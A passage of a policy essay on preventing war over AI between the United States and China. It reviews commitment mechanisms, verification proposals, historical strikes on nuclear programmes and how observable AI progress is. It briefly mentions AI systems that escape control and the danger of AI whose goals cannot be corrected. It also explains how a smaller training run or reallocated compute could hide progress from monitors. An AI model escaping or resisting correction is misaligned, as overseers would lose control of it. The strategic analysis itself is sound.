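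The last weakness is in the details of American law. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict. It defined such a conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A disarming cyberattack by AI systems might last an hour and involve no soldiers. The president can also limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. Patell and Guest suggest closing such gaps, which would make breaking a promise more politically damaging at home but not impossible.

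### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider mechanisms that do not depend on an American president's goodwill, but they admit that these need new technology and that the United States is very unlikely to accept them today.

In an escrow arrangement, the United States would place something valuable with a third party and forfeit it by breaking its promise. If the third party returned the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive state could wait until then to attack. Computer chips avoid this problem because the United States could keep many of them in a country it did not control and use them remotely for as long as it liked. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. This addresses the power shift problem directly, but only if the chips stay valuable enough for their loss to deter an attack. An aggressive United States might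 also try to capture the chips, but it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival.

Active shields would be weapons with built-in locks that let them fire only in response to an attack. A state with no other weapons could not strike first, even if a more aggressive government took office. Rivals would have to be sure that the locks worked, that they covered most of the arsenal and that nobody was secretly building unlocked weapons. The locks would also have to resist deception by both sides, since the owner might fake an attack to unlock the weapons and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler lock, such as one that disables a missile when it enters a particular country's airspace, only has to detect where the missile is.

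Automatic degradation would penalise a first strike after it began, for example by cutting power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty gives a government less room to change its mind, but a false alarm could cripple a country that had kept its word.

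The most complete guarantee would be AI that could not help subjugate another country, or would always refuse to. The United States would have to solve the problem of making AI obey such a limit, and show that it had no secret system without one. It would also have to stop the restricted AI from helping to design ordinary technology that someone could turn into a weapon, or to build an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest warn that locking in an AI's behaviour across every later generation would itself be dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong.

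### Why uncertainty makes restraint easier

In the worst case, an adversary is confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it to destroy other states. Patell and Guest think reassuring such an adversary would require great political effort and technical breakthroughs, and might still fail. They expect real adversaries to be much less sure, and therefore easier to reassure.

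Suppose China considers subjugation ten times as bad as a preventive war that would end the threat. In Patell and Guest's model, it would hold back as long as it put the chance of subjugation at 10 percent or less. If China were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the Americans would have to convince it that the chance of their abusing that advantage was no more than 10 percent. But suppose China saw a 50 percent chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if it was. China would then hold back even if it put the chance of abuse at 40 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1). Diplomacy and better laws might bring China's estimate of the chance of abuse down to 40 percent, but almost certainly not to 10 percent.

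The American promise of restraint may not have to last forever either. If China expected to catch up within two years, it would need to trust the promise for only that long. A deposit of chips might stay valuable for those two years, even if AI later made its value trivial.

Some critics object that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that avoiding a preventive war benefits the United States, and that during the Cold War the country sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning. They worry that if binding promises became possible, rivals would demand more of them, so they want mechanisms that suit a limited promise about sovereignty and little else.

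### A cartel to keep military AI visible

A government may also fear that a rival is hiding military work inside civilian AI. In Debs and Monteiro's model, such suspicion can lead a state to attack without conclusive evidence. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could not check what an AI system was for without seeing military and commercial secrets. They propose that countries still compete over AI, but that the leading states and companies agree to make military uses easy to recognise.

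They draw on the history of rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into remote, hardened silos to protect them, while space agencies kept liquid-fuelled launchers above ground to carry heavy loads. These choices made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, although arms control was not the motive. Governments could make similar choices for AI by requiring military systems to carry digital watermarks, use separate chips and networks, or keep a record of their reasoning that people can follow.

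Vaynman and Volpe call the group that would set these rules a cartel because its members would keep certain privileges and impose stricter conditions on everyone else. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that export nuclear technology, works similarly. They think a single dominant country could not enforce such rules on AI, and that even the United States and China together would be too few, partly because private companies control so much of the technology.

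Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Some buyers pay more for certified goods, as they do for wood from well-managed forests. Firms also fear exclusion. The American chemical industry stood to lose $600 million a year if it stayed outside the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Governments can provide customs checks and other enforcement that companies could not afford alone. AI companies would have similar incentives, since governments are large customers and will probably write rules whether companies like them or not.

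The cartel would reduce suspicion but would not remove the commitment problem. Vaynman and Volpe say it could work only if nobody could keep a secret advantage for long, cheating brought limited gains, and the rules did not expose companies' secrets. They also assume that the major powers will reach AI milestones at about the same time. The proposal therefore suits gradual progress much better than an intelligence explosion. It also would not cover the project that worries many writers most, a company automating its own AI research, because the company could do this without putting AI into any weapon.

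### AGI Rideout

A strategy that depended less on agreement would be useful if the cartel failed or a rival did not believe American promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes one for the United States. Its main parts are making the country's AI industry resilient enough to keep working through an attack and countering rivals' new AI-enabled military capabilities quickly enough to keep up with them.

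In nuclear strategy, a state with a second-strike capability can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. Both superpowers could do so during the Cold War, so neither had to fire first in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. The comparison with AI is loose, because a data centre that survives an attack cannot retaliate. But a rival would gain less from attacking an AI industry that could recover. If the United States could also counter a rival's new weapons, the rival would gain less from being ahead in AI, and American leaders would have less reason to panic about falling behind.

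Frelinger and Mueller see danger in the belief behind the race, that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, so they don't aim to win it. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned and fairly critical blog review, lists five assumptions that their RAND paper finds in the case for a sprint: the United States gets AGI first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be only about a third.

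They do not try to slow AI either. They want measures that would help avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and leave later leaders as many options as possible. The United States could start on these measures without China's consent, whereas an agreed slowdown would need it.

The strategy diverts money and engineers from improving AI to building backup sites. RAND partly answers this objection in a separate paper on resilience and competition. It argues that the value of AI to a country will depend on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption, which would make resilience partly a way of competing.

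The blog review's strongest criticism is that if AI improved itself fast enough, the United States might survive every attack and still fall hopelessly behind, because each countermeasure would arrive after the weapon it was meant for was out of date. The country could tolerate falling behind if James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, since it would still be safe from conquest, but resilience alone would not be enough if he is wrong.

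### Resilient Equilibrium

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), doubts the premise of the criticism about speed. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. An AI might transform one industry while making little difference to biology or strategy, where cause and effect are harder to untangle. There would then be no single moment when one country could impose its will on the rest. He thinks a growing series of separate dangers is more likely, such as engineered diseases, attacks on infrastructure and AI systems that escape control.

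Under the strategy Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on AI, keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, and above all prepare its whole society for AI-related harm. This would include strengthening cybersecurity, protecting infrastructure and practicing how to work with damaged systems.

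Mazarr believes that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He argues that the superpowers stayed at peace because neither could get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM would make the threat of one permanent. He also doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. MAIM's proponents could reply that states would start with cyberattacks on a few projects, which would need far less force. But Mazarr's objection that governments would have no clear threshold for attacking applies to small strikes as well as large ones.

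His promise not to attack is easy to make and break, and he does not expect it to solve the problem alone. But the rest of the strategy does not depend on it, because a country with strong defences would be safer even if its rival were lying.

### When protection looks like preparation

Protecting AI facilities may alarm the rival it is meant to discourage, as proponents of MAIM warn about fortified data centres. *Analytical Evaluation Report* also suggests that Beijing could see hardened American facilities as preparation to break away and gain a monopoly. If China could sabotage an American superintelligence project today but expected the work to move to protected sites over the next two years, its window of opportunity would be closing.

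In the scenario that *AI 2040* recommends (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and deliberately leave their computing power unprotected so that other countries could destroy it. This vulnerability could make promises of restraint easier to believe, because each side could punish the other for breaking them. Mueller points out that it reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage. The size and variety of the American AI industry would make that hard to arrange, even if private companies agreed.

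The size and variety of American AI also weaken the objection to protecting it. If China already could not stop American AI with a few attacks, extra security would close only a small window for attack. The objection is more serious for a single advanced project at a few sites, which China might still hope to disable.

A government can also choose what to protect first. Securing power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems would make a country less afraid of its rival's AI without shielding its own most advanced AI project from attack. China could take the same steps without threatening the United States. Hardening the largest data centres would be more provocative, so it makes more sense early, while AGI still looks distant, than during a crisis, when a rival would be looking for signs that its last chance to act was about to pass.

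## What states did when rivals sought nuclear weapons

A government that fears it is losing its last chance to stop a rival may still decide not to attack. The best evidence of how governments act in that position is how they have treated rivals' nuclear weapons programmes. Since 1945 they have considered attacking such programmes much more often than they have attacked them. Nearly all the programmes they bombed belonged to countries without nuclear weapons, and most of the attacks only delayed the programmes.

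### The American monopoly, 1945–49

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American leaders knew the monopoly would end but misjudged when. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

Winston Churchill, like Bertrand Russell, called for military action to stop the Soviet nuclear programme, according to HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak*. The US government never attacked. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, knew little about Soviet nuclear sites, and believed the Soviets were still several years from having a bomb. The Soviet army could also have responded by invading Western Europe.

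The United States, the only country that has ever had a nuclear monopoly, let it end without going to war. This is some evidence that a country with an AGI monopoly would not go to war to preserve it. But it is only one case, and a country with AGI might have far better means of attack than the United States had in 1948.

### The United States and China, 1961–64

President Kennedy came much closer to ordering an attack on China's programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs what the American government considered from declassified documents. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, who ran the arms control agency, remembered Kennedy thinking aloud about sending an unmarked aircraft to destroy the Chinese facilities.

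Kennedy first hoped that the Soviet Union, which had fallen out with China, would join him in acting against the Chinese nuclear programme. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest when Kennedy raised the subject in 1961, and later rebuffed American proposals for joint action. American officials then considered acting without the Soviets. They began contingency plans for air attacks, and after talks with a Taiwanese general in 1963 they gave more attention to covert options, including a commando raid from Taiwan. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, they also considered using tactical nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed all this as talk, but the documents show that he was central to the planning.

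These officials had poor intelligence. In December 1960 analysts had guessed that China would probably test a plutonium bomb in 1963. China instead tested a bomb made with enriched uranium in October 1964. An attack aimed mainly at plutonium production might therefore have missed the most important plant, which enriched uranium.

The officials also explored an attack before anyone had thoroughly studied what a Chinese bomb would change. In late 1963 Robert Johnson of the State Department concluded that it would not pose a major threat to American interests or alter the balance of power in East Asia. His study found that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" between the two countries, as quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Johnson expected China to probe its neighbours' borders and support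 revolutionary movements much as it already did, and he recommended no change in policy.

The study weakened the case for an attack. Acting without the Soviet Union would also have been politically damaging, and by the summer of 1964 President Lyndon Johnson was running for election. Bundy still found the use of force attractive. According to Burr and Richelson, officials continued to discuss attacking China's nuclear sites after the test, but senior officials would consider it only if China first committed a major act of aggression. Officials instead tried to slow the programme with trade controls.

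The change of president may also have mattered. *Article Review 91 on "Nuclear Beliefs"* (Volpe 2018) discusses Rachel Whitlark's theory that leaders' own beliefs help explain why states so rarely use force against nuclear programmes. Kennedy was more drawn to an attack than Johnson was, although China was closer to a bomb under Johnson. The election and the new study make it hard to know how much of the difference came from the two men's beliefs.

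### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. That August, six years after Washington had asked Moscow for help against China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Soviet Union did not attack, and it opened border talks with China in October.

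Of these cases, the 1969 Sino-Soviet crisis is the closest to a crisis between today's AI rivals, because both countries had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann uses it to dispute the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that a preventive strike on a nuclear-armed state is hard to imagine. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but its arsenal was small and it had few ways to deliver a weapon to Soviet cities. The Soviet Union still held back, even though it was much stronger and had already exchanged fire with China. It is unclear whether fear of Chinese nuclear retaliation was the reason. The Soviet Union would also have risked a long land war, and it may have let its threat to strike become known mainly to get China to negotiate.

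Fuhrmann's survey includes several other governments that considered an attack and did not carry it out.

| Date | Considered attacking | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona complex | Egypt had plans for a strike but never made it |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa's enrichment plant | Moscow asked for American help and did not get it |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant | Indira Gandhi approved a strike, but India cancelled it at the last minute |
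| 1994 | United States | North Korea's nuclear sites | Washington thought an attack would cost too much and made a deal that later collapsed |

India's case was probably the most dangerous. Fuhrmann thinks that a strike on Kahuta could well have started a war between India and Pakistan.

### Iraq, 1981

Israel expected Iraq to build several nuclear bombs and use them. Israel first tried diplomacy, and in 1977 it asked Iran about a joint attack. Iranian aircraft did minor damage to Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

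Supporters of the raid say that it kept Iraq from getting a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it caused much delay, partly because the reactor was not well suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, although the programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

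This dispute depends on what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, so no single figure for the delay can settle it. If Saddam Hussein would have started a weapons programme anyway, the raid probably delayed an Iraqi bomb by making the work harder, but otherwise it hastened Iraq's pursuit of one. Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the weapons programme began after the raid favours the second view, although Saddam might have started one later if the reactor had been finished.

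Iraq also learned to hide its work. During the 1991 war, American aircraft missed some nuclear facilities because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. A thesis summarised in History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* calls the raid a one-time benefit because later targets would be better protected and more dispersed. RAND argues in its 2006 study of first strikes that permanently removing such a threat would usually require replacing the government behind it. Delaying the threat could still be worthwhile if that government was likely to fall soon.

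### Syria, 2007

Israel had more success in Syria. In September 2007, its aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help, before the reactor began operating. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but that an attack without warning or a public justification would do too much political damage.

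The raid on Syria did Israel little harm. Syria did not retaliate, few leaders condemned Israel, and Syria bulldozed the ruins to hide what had been there. Still, INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli study of the two raids, lists sanctions and all-out war among the risks of such attacks. One successful raid does not show that those risks are small.

Writers disagree about how Syria responded to the raid. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) says that Syria, like Iraq, intensified its weapons programme. But 19FortyFive's *History Unlearned* counts the raid as a success and notes that nobody found any enrichment or reprocessing plants in Syria. The second account is more convincing because there is no known successor programme, though Syria obstructed inspectors. The civil war that began in 2011 makes it impossible to say how much of the lasting delay came from the raid.

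### Stuxnet and covert sabotage

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran had to replace about 1,000 machines but did not go to war over the attack. Estimates of how long the worm delayed Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to about two years.

In *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, Horschig finds that cyberattacks may delay a nuclear programme while they stay secret, but rarely stop one, and that killing scientists has had modest effects at best. Iran's programme continued after the Stuxnet cyberattack, which she thinks encouraged Iran to press on, and after several assassinations that she lists as suspected Israeli operations.

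Stuxnet is the best precedent for the milder kinds of sabotage in MAIM. It caused real damage without starting a war, which supports the claim that states will risk covert attacks more readily than bombing. It gives less support to the claim that the threat of sabotage deters states, since Iran kept enriching uranium after it learned of the attack.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran could have built a bomb fairly quickly if it had decided to. According to Just Security's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons*, American intelligence agencies had consistently judged that Iran was not making one. Israel attacked on 13 June. Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) suggests that Israel attacked then because its strikes in 2024 had weakened Iran's air defences and because American talks with Iran were moving slowly.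 Israel therefore had a window of opportunity, which would shrink as Iran repaired its defences.

According to CSIS's *What Do the Israeli Strikes Mean for Iran's Nuclear Program*, Israel apparently wanted its strikes to do lasting damage to the program, including the loss of Iranian expertise. The United States joined the attack and dropped bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. 19FortyFive reports that the bombs disabled centrifuges there without destroying the site. The attacks also wrecked surface buildings and electrical systems at Natanz, but the underground parts of the Isfahan complex survived. Estimates of the delay to Iran's program ranged from months to a few years.

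After the attack, Iran fired missiles at Israel and broke off its talks with the United States, and its parliament voted to suspend cooperation with international inspectors. Less inspection makes it harder to know how long any delay to the nuclear program has lasted. Just Security argues that the attack made an Iranian bomb more likely in the long run. Eisenstadt (2025), in *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, replies that the situation was already dangerous, because Iran was accumulating highly enriched uranium, resuming weapons-related research and expanding its missile force. Eisenstadt also thinks that Iranians who want to keep the option of a bomb without building one may still win the argument.

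The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, about eight months after the June strikes. Iran's retaliation included the drone attacks on data centres in the Gulf. The June strikes had settled little, since the war began before the delay they caused to the nuclear programme was due to end, on the longer estimates. But a war of that size usually has several aims, so it is a poor measure of how long bombing can delay a nuclear programme.

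### How often states attack

Counts of attacks on nuclear programs vary widely because researchers define an attack differently. An article from the Belfer Center counts arguably only three attacks up to 2007 that specifically targeted nuclear facilities: those on a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway during the Second World War, on Osirak and on the Syrian reactor. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 by including raids during wider wars. Horschig counts 70 known operations between 1940 and 2023 because she also includes cyberattacks, assassinations and other sabotage, some of it against countries that already had nuclear weapons.

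Horschig finds a slight upward trend, with 15 operations in the early 2020s, though part of the rise might come from better reporting of cyberattacks. Israel accounts for many of the cases, so the counts partly reflect one country's policy towards a few enemies. Lawfare likewise describes military action against nuclear programmes as an exception, pursued mostly by Israel.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, used data on all the occasions they could identify between 1941 and 2000 when a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two had different foreign policy interests.

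The result for past fighting is statistically strong. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and researchers who reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code got the same figures. The rerun confirms the calculation but does not test whether the study classified the cases correctly. Because the study counts serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks, it explains which programmes alarm other states better than it explains why most are not attacked.

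The study found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation stops states from attacking. Yet the United States held back from attacking North Korea because of the likely military consequences, and Indian officials worried about condemnation. Both cases count as serious consideration of an attack, which may explain the apparent conflict. Such concerns may do little to stop a frightened government from planning an attack but still stop it from carrying one out.

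Other studies look at military conflict more generally. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared countries' progress towards nuclear weapons with the start of military conflicts. Their results support the idea that a weapons programme gives other states reason to fight before it is complete. Schub's *Unfair Fights* (2017) finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts out much stronger than the rising one. It also finds that preventive conflict is not particularly likely in power transitions near equality, which other theorists consider especially dangerous.

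Schub's result fits Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, where the attacker was far stronger in the air and could expect to win easily. If it also applies to AI, the United States and China are less likely to fight than power transition theory or Copeland's theory of two-power systems implies. A weak country that tried to build AGI would be in more danger of attack than either of them.

### Whether attacks slow or speed up programmes

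Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 had modest results overall. Peacetime attacks caused some delay to nuclear programs. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

Horschig concludes that attacks have worked best when the target was still far from a bomb. But at that stage the attacker has the weakest evidence that the target wants one, and the least legal justification for attacking. If it waits for better evidence, it may face several protected sites instead of one. The Syrian raid came early, while the 2025 attacks on Iran came late.

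Petrovics tested whether outside pressure makes governments reduce or expand their nuclear programmes. Her working paper covers states that sought nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012, with 954 yearly observations in the basic comparison. She measures each programme by its plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium.

| In the year before | Observations | Programme shrank | No change | Programme grew |
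|---|---|---|---|---|
| No military dispute | 248 | 6.5% | 83.1% | 10.5% |
| Target of a military dispute | 706 | 8.6% | 75.2% | 16.2% |

In these raw figures, military disputes were associated with more growth and slightly more shrinkage. After Petrovics controlled for other policies and the period, a dispute multiplied the odds of growth by about 1.9 and the odds of shrinkage by about 2.8. Petrovics emphasises the danger that force will backfire, but the estimates give at least as much support to the view that force can push a programme in either direction.

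These results provide little evidence about bombing in particular, because most of the observations involve military disputes of any kind. A border clash counts even if it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. An attack that destroys a plant can also make a programme look smaller, although the government may be more determined to get a bomb.

Petrovics finds better results for agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation. Programmes shrank in 12 percent of the observations with such an agreement and 5 percent of those without one, and the agreements did not significantly increase programme growth. This gives some support to reassurance, but governments already willing to compromise may have been more likely to sign.

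### How far the comparison applies to AI

The most important difference is that the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel did not face that risk when it bombed Iraq and Syria. Fuhrmann and Kreps limited their study to targets without nuclear weapons, so their finding about retaliation cannot show how a government would weigh a nuclear response. The Soviet decision in 1969 and Iraq's unsuccessful missile attack on Israel's Dimona complex in 1991 are more relevant. Iraq attacked a nuclear-armed state's reactor, but it was already at war and under heavy bombardment.

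Nuclear weapons protect a state much less against covert action than against open attack. Horschig cites reports that the United States interfered with North Korea's missile tests after it had the bomb, and that Russian hackers targeted American nuclear laboratories in 2022. These cases suggest that the United States and China would be more likely to use sabotage than open force against each other's AI projects.

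A second difference could make AI more dangerous. A first nuclear weapon mainly helps a weaker country deter attack, which is partly why Robert Johnson thought the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb. Governments may fear that AGI would instead let a rival overcome their deterrent. If they believed that, they would have more reason to attack than Kennedy did. If James Fearon is right that deterrence would survive AGI, Johnson's advice would apply to AI as well.

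AGI is also harder to recognise than a bomb. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and a country usually needs specialised plants before it can conduct one. American analysts still misjudged the date of the first Soviet test and the design of the first Chinese bomb. AGI may have no equivalent of a test, so a government might never find a clear moment to attack, or might attack a project that was far from AGI. The nuclear cases also provide little evidence about whether sabotage could disable an AI project, which has different weak points from a reactor.

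Israel bombed the Osirak reactor although it was officially civilian, supplied by France for peaceful purposes and monitored by international inspectors. An attacker that distrusts its rival may see civilian use as a disguise. This gives some reason to doubt the view of Rendall and colleagues, who find it hard to imagine a war over an AI project that looks like ordinary business.

The record also leaves out programmes that governments never started because they feared an attack. If 20 countries wanted nuclear weapons, ten gave up the idea for fear of being bombed, and two of the other ten were attacked, historians would see force used against a fifth of the programmes but miss that the threat of force had prevented ten more. Nobody can count such cases reliably, since a government that decides against a bomb may have many reasons. Some governments also gave up without any threat of force.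 In the 1970s, the United States used its security ties to stop South Korea from buying a reprocessing plant and to make Taiwan close a reactor, according to RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025).

Past attacks can also look more effective than attacks on other programmes would be, because the recorded delays come disproportionately from easy targets. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility when Israel attacked, whereas larger and better protected programmes more often escaped attack.

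A 2025 RAND commentary suggests that the strikes on Iran may deter other countries from seeking nuclear weapons. A 2006 RAND study predicted that preventive attacks would deter mainly weak states, while stronger ones would be better able to develop weapons in ways that are harder to attack. The United States and China have far more resources than any country that has given up a nuclear programme under threat, so fear of attack is more likely to make them protect their AI projects than abandon them.

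## Whether a rival's lead could be seen in time and stopped

A government that wanted to stop a rival's AGI project, or deter it by threatening sabotage, would have to recognise the project in time and halt it for long enough to matter. AI projects need conspicuous data centres, but these also serve ordinary customers, and much recent progress has come from ideas that outsiders cannot see.

### What a rival can observe

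Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a large cluster of AI chips consumes power, needs cooling and networking, and depends on a concentrated and often brittle supply chain. Satellites can find the building that houses it, and trade records give some idea of how many chips a country has. Hiring and publications hint at what researchers are working on, and anyone can test a model once a company has released it.

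Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, warns against relying too much on chips, computing power and data centres to judge a rival's progress. New algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, and none of them is visible from a satellite. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models needed. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

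A government can make two kinds of mistake with such evidence. It might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that the rival is racing ahead, or it might miss a new model design that does put the rival ahead. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence, because most large AI projects are harmless. Suppose a rival has 20 large projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence, and an intelligence agency has a 90 percent chance of recognising the dangerous project and a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average, the agency would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

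Arnold thinks China can probably monitor American progress more easily than the United States can monitor China's, because security at American laboratories is lax, while the Chinese state can watch its own researchers closely. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies publish, but would find it harder to get inside the companies. If the United States stays ahead, China has more to fear from being overtaken and can also see more of its rival's progress. That makes China less likely to attack out of ignorance, but more likely to notice a real American breakthrough.

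### Compute as a warning sign

Many proposals for monitoring AI rely on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. In December 2026 Anthropic published figures that make compute a less reliable sign of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent capability gains and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

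Anthropic once called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says a threshold at that level could miss capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead.

A training run of 10²⁵ operations would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres than one of 10²⁶. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the larger run would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months and draw about 48 megawatts. The smaller run would need about 3,200 chips and 5 megawatts over the same period.

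In an anonymous forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. That goes a little too far. As a reply to the post notes, Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, so the largest may have used more compute. Companies also use their chips for more than training a single model. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Kaplan still describes it as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

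In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute raised to the power 0.45. If AI gave a company ten times as much research labour but its compute stayed the same, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. For progress to be ten times as fast, the company would need ten times the compute as well. An intelligence explosion would therefore probably require a great deal of computing power, even if no single training run looked unusual.

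But the company might already have much of that power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 66 percent of its compute to make its models more capable, and of another that has agreed to slow down and uses 20 percent. A company that moved from the second pattern to the first would have 3.3 times as much compute for this research without any new buildings or chips. A satellite would show the same data centre using roughly the same power. A rival could therefore judge fairly well from a country's total compute what it could attempt, but would learn little about what it is attempting now.

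### What insiders can tell

Even with better access, a state could miss a rival's gains if it looked at the wrong measure. Companies track pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text during the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed using it to set common limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a spy who stole only the loss figures would have missed it.

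The clearest test of inside access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). With Anthropic's cooperation, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, saw confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. METR estimated that AI accounted for 80 percent of the past year's acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after adjusting for growth in research compute.

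MAIM depends on this question, because its proponents want states to act when AI systems take over AI research completely. Even with a company's help, outside experts cannot agree on how much of this research AI is doing now. Outsiders also cannot easily settle the matter by testing the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in public models. A foreign government would know less than any of these researchers and would also have to allow for deliberate deception.

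### The American lead and fast following

In the latest measurements, from 2026, the best Chinese models are about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* put the gap at about six months in 2025, so it seems to have changed little even though models have improved greatly. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best internal systems could be larger or smaller.

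A follower can keep up partly because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests 16- to 60-fold for recent models. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that a few unusually wasteful models drive the higher estimate, so sixfold is the safer figure.

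| If the compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Share still needed after 4 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55% | 30% | 17% |
| 16 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 60 | 26% | 7% | 2% |

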